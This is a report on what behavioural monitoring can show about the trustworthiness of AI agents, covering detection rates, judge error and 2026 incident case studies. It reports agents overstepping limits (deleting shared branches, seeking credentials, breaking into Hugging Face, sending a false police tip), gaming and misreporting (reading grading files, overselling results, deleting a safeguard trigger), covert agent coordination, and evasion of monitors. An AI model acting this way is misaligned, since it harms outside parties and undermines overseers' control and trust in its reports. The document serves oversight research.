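# What behavioural monitoring can and cannot establish about the trustworthiness of AI agents

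## What is behavioural monitoring, and when is trust in an AI agent warranted?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, instructions and permissions that carries out tasks over many steps. Organisations use agents to write software and handle customer requests, often without a person approving each step. Behavioural monitoring means recording and reviewing what an agent does in use. The reviewer may be software, another model or a person. People most often trust an agent because they have monitored it and it has behaved well.

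The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of an AI system in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. On this account, good monitoring can detect plain mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved.

### One session and its record

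Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why some refunds charge tax twice and fix the bug. The agent searches the code for the refund function, reads two files, runs the existing tests, changes six lines, runs the tests again and reports that the bug is gone. The transcript of this session records the developer's request, any standing instructions, each tool call (a command the agent uses to search, edit or run something) and its result, and the agent's closing message. It may also include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts.

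*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 real sessions of this kind, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. They come from public code repositories whose developers had opted into a logging tool. Over 45% of the tool calls are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Agents tend to read and search before they edit. Only about 6,600 sessions include reasoning text. In 48% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it handed at least one task to a subagent, so a reviewer may have several transcripts to follow. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns, so many transcripts already contain a user's judgement of the work.

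The shop is in the best position to judge the refund fix, because it has the code and knows who was allowed to authorise what. The model's developer may see much less. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company can follow a whole Claude Code session because Claude Code is its own product. When a customer builds an agent on Anthropic's programming interface, Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests into a session, and it cannot see whether a person checks the result later.

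Developers see more of the agents they run themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. The system begins with activation probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal computations. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and then human responders take over.

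Outside evaluators need someone to grant them access. In one pilot, Anthropic let three research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data through a privacy-preserving tool. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes going further by placing independent evaluators inside a developer to test specific claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every internal deployment. A deployment here is one setting in which an agent works, with its own tasks, users, tools and permissions.

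### Testing, blocking and later review

Observation can happen at three points. Before release, testers give the agent prepared tasks in a setting where errors do no harm. During use, a monitor can stop an action before it takes effect. Afterwards, reviewers can read transcripts, routinely or because something went wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, and that it may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

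Claude Code's "auto mode" is an example of blocking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, search, and edit inside the project without a check, since the user can inspect and undo edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In the refund example, the classifier would not examine the six changed lines, but it might examine the command that runs the tests.

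Blocking also changes the evidence. If a monitor stops the agent from deleting a database, the database stays intact, and an organisation that counts only damage will record the session as good, even though the attempt matters more than the outcome when judging the agent.

### Reliability, compliance and trustworthiness

People use "trustworthy" in at least three senses, and a record can be good evidence for one while having little bearing on the others.

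An agent is reliable if it usually succeeds at its task, but its success rate alone leaves out much about its reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness (whether performance survives faults and rewordings), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task half of the time scores 0. Both succeed in 50% of runs, but a company could use the consistent one by giving it only the tasks it can do. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability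 had brought only small gains in reliability.

The end result can also mislead, so *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole course of an agent's work on a task. For example, if an agent is asked to fix a bug in a refund function, all tests pass whether it repairs the function or deletes the one test that exposed the bug.

Compliance means staying within one's authority, and an agent can do its job well without complying. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third failed a check before a software release and tried again with a setting that skips the check. Anthropic classes behaviour like this as overeager, meaning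 that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had approved. If the third agent's retry had worked, it would have raised the agent's measured success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of preset constraints. Their safety score then brings in severity:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

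Severity is scored up to 1, for the worst class of harm. An agent that wipes a production database once in every hundred tasks, and otherwise breaks no rule, would get a safety score of 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare catastrophes. The example suggests that the safety score can hide them too, so it needs the same caution even when reported alone.

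Trustworthiness requires more than reliability and compliance, which are rates that a reviewer can measure over a set of runs. A trustworthy agent would also succeed and stay within its authority in situations that nobody has yet observed, including when it is unwatched and when the stakes are high. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably leave value alignment outside their scope, since they set out to measure behaviour under ordinary variation and accidental faults.

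Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, try to make the wider notion measurable. They define an agent's trustworthiness as a profile of five properties: reliability, robustness, safety, social-ethical alignment and operational integrity (coping with tool failures and tight budgets, and leaving an auditable trail). They average each property over all the scenarios the agent will meet in deployment, weighted by how often each scenario occurs. This definition applies to the whole deployed system, including prompts, tools and guardrails, so an assessment of a model does not automatically carry over when a company gives it new permissions.

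An expected value is still an average, so if one session in a million gives the agent a chance to do serious damage unobserved, its behaviour in that session barely affects the value. Qi and colleagues allow evaluators to give dangerous scenarios extra weight, but this only helps with scenarios that somebody has thought to include.

### Warranted trust

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the AI system and trust as an attitude of its users, who have to calibrate their trust to avoid distrusting a trustworthy system or trusting an untrustworthy one.

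*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) bases its definitions on a sociological account of trust between people. A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust therefore requires a risk that A recognises. The paper adds an idea from philosophical work by Hawley and Tallant, that one always trusts a system to do something in some context, and calls what the system is trusted to do a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

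To test the causal condition, an evaluator measures how much users trust the model, secretly makes the model worse or replaces it with a perfect one, and measures their trust again. Trust based on a polished interface will not change, which shows that it was unwarranted even if the original model was good. An organisation that relies on monitoring can apply the same test by asking whether its records would have looked different if the agent had been worse.

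Jacovi and colleagues call trust that comes from observed behaviour "extrinsic" and compare it to trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. (Their "intrinsic" trust comes from following a system's reasoning and finding it sound.) Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the method of evaluation. It assumes that the observations represent the conditions in which the user will rely on the system, that those conditions will not drift much, and that a good result implies the system can keep the contract. Records from live use are the most representative because they come from the real work, but nobody controls which situations turn up in them.

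Jacovi and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a capability, on the ground that automation has no real intent. They were writing about systems that score loan applicants or classify medical samples, and this part of their account fits agents badly. Almost any competent agent is capable of leaving other people's credentials alone, but the shop needs to know whether it will do so when the credentials are within reach and it is stuck on the task. The contract for an agent therefore has to cover what it would do as well as what it can do.

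With that amendment, warranted trust is reliance that the evidence justifies for a stated task, under stated conditions, up to a stated level of harm. A few months of good bug fixes might justify letting the agent edit refund code that a colleague can revert, but not letting it pay out refunds. The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm a failure could do. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is far stricter than spelling correction requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly announced automated approval as the normal setting for most subscribers but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

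### Trust as reduced checking

If trust means accepting vulnerability, people should check less when they trust more. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) bases an experiment on this idea, in which AI agents do the trusting.

Four agents play repeated rounds of an escape game. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent volunteers the correct four-part password. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or spend one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so checking indefinitely is also dangerous. Three of the agents are copies of the model under study. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen controls when D is right or wrong. The other agents never see D's errors directly and have to infer them from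 conflicting answers or a volunteer's death.

Some models check more than others, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Chen measured trust as any drop in checking below that baseline.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong only in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
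| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell somewhat, though Chen reports that drop as significant in the main text but not in the appendix. After a single failure in the first game, most of the more capable models checked more than they would have with a teammate that never failed, but Sonnet's total checking did not change. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed their renewed checks at D. The Claude models' suspicion stayed on D far more after two failures in a row than after two failures spread apart.

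Refusing to trust also had drawbacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest coins in every scenario, and 99% of its agents' deaths happened in rounds when nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1, which checked least, earned the most. The samples are small (five runs per model with the reliable teammate), the puzzles are easy, and the rewards are particular to this game, so the ranking means little outside it.

In one of the failure schedules, D was right for three games and wrong in the next two. Opus and Sonnet checked more over that run than they did with a flawless D, but during the first three games they could not distinguish this D from a flawless one. Reduced checking measures how much an agent trusts D. Whether that trust is warranted depends on facts about D that the first three games did not reveal.

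Reduced checking by people is harder to interpret. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced one kind of checking with another. People also approve some requests without really checking them. In a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic commissioned, a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests because the testers had got used to clicking, not because the agent had improved.

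### Three claims that a record might support

Suppose the shop now has 500 transcripts from its coding agent, with no reported failure in any of them. Reliability engineers would call this a clean record, and people might use it to support three quite different claims.

The most modest claim is that the agent fixed bugs and did not exceed its authority in those 500 sessions. Even this goes beyond the record, because the absence of reported failures means there were none only if the logs captured everything that mattered and the reviewers recognised any failures they saw.

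A manager deciding whether to keep the agent wants to know whether failures will be rare under similar conditions. Answering that requires defining failure, describing the conditions of use (the agent's mix of tasks, users, tools and permissions), and calculating how low a failure rate 500 good sessions can establish.

The third claim is about what the agent is disposed to do in other settings, such as when it has access to the payment system or when nobody will read the logs. None of the 500 sessions took place in such a setting. To infer the third claim from the record, the shop needs a reason to believe that whatever produced the good behaviour in the refund code would also operate in the new setting, because two agents with quite different dispositions could have produced the same 500 transcripts.

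## What does monitoring of deployed agents miss?

A harmful act by an agent becomes a reported incident only after several steps. A log must record the act, and a person or program must select that part of the log for review. A monitor must then flag it, and a person must read the flag, recognise the act as serious and tell someone who can respond. If any step fails, the shop's 500 transcripts yield no reported incident, just as if the act had never happened.

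### From the act to the report

Suppose the shop now runs many agents. It records and reviews 80% of their activity, which is its coverage. Its monitor flags 70% of the harmful acts within that activity. Staff have time to read half of the flags, and they escalate 90% of the harmful acts they read about. Each percentage is a share of what got through the step before, so the detection rate, the share of actual misbehaviour that monitoring finds and reports, is

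0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.252

or about 25%. If four harmful acts occur, and the shop's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, the probability that all four go unreported is (1 − 0.252)⁴, or about 31%. The same arithmetic applies to any measured rate of misbehaviour: a shop that reports one incident per thousand sessions has probably had about four.

Reading more of a monitor's flags can improve detection more than making the monitor more sensitive. Raising the flagging rate from 70% to 95% would lift the detection rate from 25% to only 34%, while reading every flag would lift it to 50%. A more sensitive monitor could even lower the detection rate if it produced many more false alarms, because the same staff would then read a smaller share of the flags.

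Assuming independence understates the chance that the shop hears nothing, since incidents of one kind often come from one place. Suppose that 80% coverage means the shop monitors four deployments in five and ignores the fifth, and that all the harmful acts happen in a single deployment. The probability that four acts all go unreported rises to 38%. With 40 acts, the probability that none is reported is 20%, compared with about one in 100,000 if the acts were independent.

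Anthropic's review of its own records had a gap of this kind. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the tests connected to the internet. It found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident from January, evidence of which the company had held for about seven months.

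Anthropic then ran a filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million (roughly 2%) that it flagged. The review found the same four severe incidents and no others. This result is reassuring about unauthorised access over the internet, which the filter was built to find, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. It also relies on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. Few organisations could search on this scale, and providers can check even less where they are not allowed to keep or read their customers' data.

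### Effects outside the agent's own log

When an agent runs a helper script, its transcript records the command but not which files the script read, which other programs it started or which servers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the agent in an isolated environment and records its network traffic and its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or starts another program. It also records these for every process the agent launches, so the evidence does not depend on the agent's account of itself.

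The study tested this on 77 tasks, with three models and three runs per task, and looked at the tasks where all three runs passed. In 18% of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task. In 7% it had read the files used to grade it, and in 17% it had not used the guidance developers supplied. One task asked the agent to find the fabricated references in a bibliography. The agent named the right three and passed all nine tests, but none of the lookups prescribed in the guidance had worked. It had relied on odd-looking identifiers and the lack of a match in one database, a method that could easily fail on a better forgery.

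Unrelated activity may be harmless, and these were benchmark tasks rather than live work. The more direct safety test used fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules detected four of five categories of planted attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. But someone has to write each rule in advance, and a system call can show that an agent opened a customer's file but not whether the user had allowed it.

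This kind of monitoring also covers only the machine the agent runs on. If an agent changes something on another organisation's server, that organisation may have a better record of the change. In September 2026, outside researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

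### Violations that raise no error

Choosing transcripts for review by looking for errors can miss policy violations. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies a simulated airline whose customer-service agent has to follow a written policy that its tools do not enforce. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a booking exists, but not whether the policy allows anyone to cancel it. If the agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, the tool reports success and the agent tells the customer that the ticket is cancelled. The transcript shows no error, even though the airline's database now records a cancellation that the policy forbids.

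Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, five times on each of 50 tasks. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. The researchers could detect these failures because the benchmark compares each task's final database with the correct one, but an airline has no such reference for its real customers' requests.

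The 78% may include ordinary mistakes that broke no rule. A remedy that Reddy and colleagues tried gives better evidence of rule-breaking. They added four "gates", short programs that compare a proposed change with the booking and the policy, and reject the change if the policy forbids it. The gates raised the success rate to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. Nearly all of the original gain came from the gate for cancellations, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so an organisation that relies on gates has to check them too. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also attempted forbidden changes. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

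This result comes from one simulated domain, and the gates added little in a retail version where the tools enforced their own rules. How easily the online shop can detect violations therefore depends largely on where it puts its rules. If the payment system refuses any refund larger than the original order, an agent that tries to pay too much produces an error that a monitor can find. If only the agent's instructions forbid it, someone has to compare each refund with its order to find an overpayment.

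### Harm spread over several sessions or delayed

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can also miss harm that several agents cause together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, on May 12, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, and the store became an unauthorised message board. A reviewer who saw only the May 12 session might have found the note sensible.

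Agents built a new board in July, after OpenAI had cleared the old one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some assigned tasks to others, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the group useful information.

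In this case, many single transcripts would have alarmed a reviewer, because agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But a reviewer could not have learned the scale of the operation, or how its parts fitted together, from any single transcript. For that, the investigators needed the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. This was so much text that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some of the records were also incomplete, and agents had altered small parts of others.

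Harm can also pass from one session to the next. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model came across material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the software store, so neither group's transcripts contain the whole break-in.

Other harm begins only after the session ends. The shop's coding agent might fix the double-tax bug but introduce a rounding error that matters only when the tax rate changes in January. During the OpenAI incident, agents placed altered software in the internal store under a trusted name. It could have done damage whenever another program fetched it, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Reviewing transcripts sooner or more carefully would not solve this problem for the shop. It also needs a way to trace a fault found in January back to the session that caused it and change that session's mark from good to bad.

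### What companies publish about their monitoring

The percentages in the shop's example are invented, and outsiders cannot get real ones for the largest developers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the agents they use internally. "Offline" here means that review happens after the agent has acted. Monitoring models read transcripts and flag suspicious ones, which people then judge. The companies test this process by writing synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful act a misaligned agent might commit, and checking whether the monitors flag them.

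GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring system from what the companies have published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. If the shop published the same figure, it would report 70%, and its customers could not tell whether the detection rate was 25% or 65%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence of effectiveness if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

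GovAI asks companies to report four quantities:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

For the shop, the three shares would be 80%, 35% and 90%, which multiply to the same 25% detection rate. The time lag matters separately, because a report that arrives after the damage can only help with the next incident.

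GovAI also asks that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the measured shares mean little otherwise. This may be the hardest request to meet. After the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught them. Its live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Its offline monitors missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic had never run a pre-release test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it could have scored well on the attacks it had thought of and still had no warning of this incident.

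### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how these steps worked in practice. Both happened in the developers' own tests, where a company can normally see far more of what agents do than it can when customers run them.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of anyone.

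In Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked the model's actions against this list might well have let the tip through. A reviewer could recognise the problem only by noticing that the claim was false and that real detectives might read it.

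The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. That limited the harm but alerted nobody to what had happened. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to October 7, 81 days after the model sent the form. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

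Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this case and several others, including some where Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect in the real world. This is correct for the tip, but the spam label limited its effect, not Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

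### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as specified. They looked for ways to cheat, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to try to find out how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI's technical report and public summary show what people and monitoring tools noticed, and when.

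| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Evaluations and training continued |
| June 27 | Unusual scanning of the internal network | A security monitoring tool | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
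| July 5 | Failure of the software store | A monitoring alert | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the store offline; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | A break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| July 19 | Unusual requests involving the store's credentials | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation, and on July 20 connected its agents to the break-in |

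Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, so OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible. Nearly eight weeks had passed since a team first saw the message board.

In this incident, the detection software did better than the people who received its warnings. It raised an alert on June 27, one day after agents first gained administrator access to the store and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders even identified the message board. But the leaders who dealt with the July 5 alert did not know that the board existed or that communication between agents mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen the board. They treated the problem as a security fault, fixed it, and let the evaluations restart. In terms of the shop example, the losses came at the end of the chain, where people have to recognise an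 act as serious and report it.

The July 19 alert was also partly luck. It concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have made the connection to OpenAI anyway.

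Coverage also failed, because OpenAI had not switched on its chain-of-thought monitors for these evaluations, although it was already using them on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but the estimate was made with hindsight, and a page helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, the default was to let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed this, and for the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

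### What monitoring caught quickly

People could act quickly once they treated an alert as serious. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the software store that agents were using to exchange messages. The July 19 alert came the same day agents gained control of a research cluster.

OpenAI has also found and published less dramatic cases. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Bühler and colleagues describe two of OpenAI's published cases. In one, an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without permission, to get a web address it could cite. In the other, agents were supposed to build a spreadsheet from local files only,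 but a fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service. Each of these acts crossed a clear boundary within one task, which makes it much easier to recognise than a note that becomes dangerous only when hundreds of agents answer it.

Live monitoring can almost eliminate the delay for acts of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Those criteria don't cover an agent that was supposed to be on the internet and filled in a form there, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Philadelphia.

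## How is the rate of misbehaviour measured, and can it predict rarer failures?

The incidents of summer 2026 show what agents can do but not how often they do it. To estimate a rate, researchers define a behaviour, look for it in a sample of transcripts and divide the number of cases by the number of sessions. The result depends on whose sessions they sample, how they define the behaviour and how often their judge is wrong.

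### Two behaviours in 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce, which makes software for analysing agent transcripts, published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* in August 2026. The paper reports how often coding agents did two things in about 8,600 real sessions. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, the public collection described by Baumann and colleagues, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

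An agent oversells its success when it describes its work to the user more favourably than the transcript supports, for example by saying that tests pass when it never ran them. Monitor evasion is when an agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission, for example by disabling a test or merging unreviewed code.

Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged each transcript against a written rubric. For overselling, it had to list what the agent told the user, look for the evidence behind each claim, and decide whether a reasonable user would be misled. It also marked whether the case was severe, which required flagrant conduct or serious consequences. In one severe case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. In a case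 of monitor evasion, a safeguard stopped an agent from editing code directly, and the agent deleted the safeguard's trigger.

To build the judge, Transluce had Claude Fable draft the rubrics from descriptions and annotated examples, and staff then edited them. Staff tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked the cases marked severe, rewrote the rubrics, and repeated this several times. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the strongest case it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Most of this work targeted false accusations. Apart from a comparison with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, it could reveal little about severe cases the judge had missed.

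| Source of sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Any severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

### Why one agent has no single rate

Monitor evasion was about twenty times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. This may be partly because agents in SWE-chat had more opportunities to evade review. A single user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules for code review. If only one session in five had such rules, a rate of 1.9% across all sessions would correspond to 9.5% of the sessions where evasion was possible.

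Differences in opportunity also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each evade review in 10% of the sessions that require it, but developers use the first mainly on strict projects and the second mainly on personal experiments. If 80% of the first model's sessions require review and 20% of the second's do, their measured rates across all sessions will be 8% and 2%. Transluce warns against comparing models for this reason. Its chart shows Claude Haiku 4.5 overselling in 62% of sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 17%, but each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. A fair comparison would give them the same tasks. The Haiku figure also rests on only 37 sessions, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 76%.

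A different definition of misbehaviour gives different numbers from much the same data. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They counted only problems to which a developer had visibly objected, and found 16,118 such episodes. This count leaves out false claims that the user never noticed, which Transluce counts as overselling, but includes misunderstood requests, which need not involve overselling. Violations of a developer's explicit instructions also varied by tool, making up 49% of episodes with command-line agents but 32% with agents inside a code editor, where faulty code was much more common.

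The online shop therefore cannot adopt 1.9% as its own agent's rate. SWE-chat's contributors are early adopters, and about 69% of its data comes from Claude Code. The shop's developers may set different tasks and enforce different rules. The figures are useful to the shop mainly as a warning that such behaviour occurs in ordinary work, and as a reason to measure it in its own transcripts.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

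A judge can miss misbehaviour or see it where there is none. Its sensitivity is the share of sessions with real misbehaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean sessions that it passes. The rate it reports mixes real cases with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which researchers have long used for medical screening tests:

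true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language-model judges. Transluce did not publish its judge's sensitivity or specificity, so suppose they are 80% and 99%. The 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion then becomes

(0.019 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.79

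or about 1.1%. In 10,000 sessions there would be about 114 real cases, of which the judge would flag 91. It would also flag 99 of the 9,886 clean sessions. More than half of its accusations would be false, even though it was right about 99% of clean sessions.

For rare behaviour, small changes in specificity make a large difference:

| Assumed specificity | True rate if the judge reports 1.9% and has 80% sensitivity |
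|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 99.5% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 98.5% | 0.5% |
| 98% | below zero, so the assumptions cannot all be right |

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates the rate of rare behaviour and understates the rate of common behaviour. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity overstates true rates below about 4.8% and understates those above it. If the same sensitivity and specificity applied to overselling of any severity, the observed rate of 34.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 43%.

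Transluce's own sessions suggest that 99% specificity is too pessimistic. At that level, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 37 of the 3,671 sessions for severe evasion, but it flagged one at most. If its false-positive rate was equally low on SWE-chat, nearly all the severe cases there are real, and the true rate is closer to 2.4% than to 1.1%. But a judge has many more chances to raise a false alarm in a session full of review rules than in one with none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each. Using one set for different groups of users requires the same assumption.

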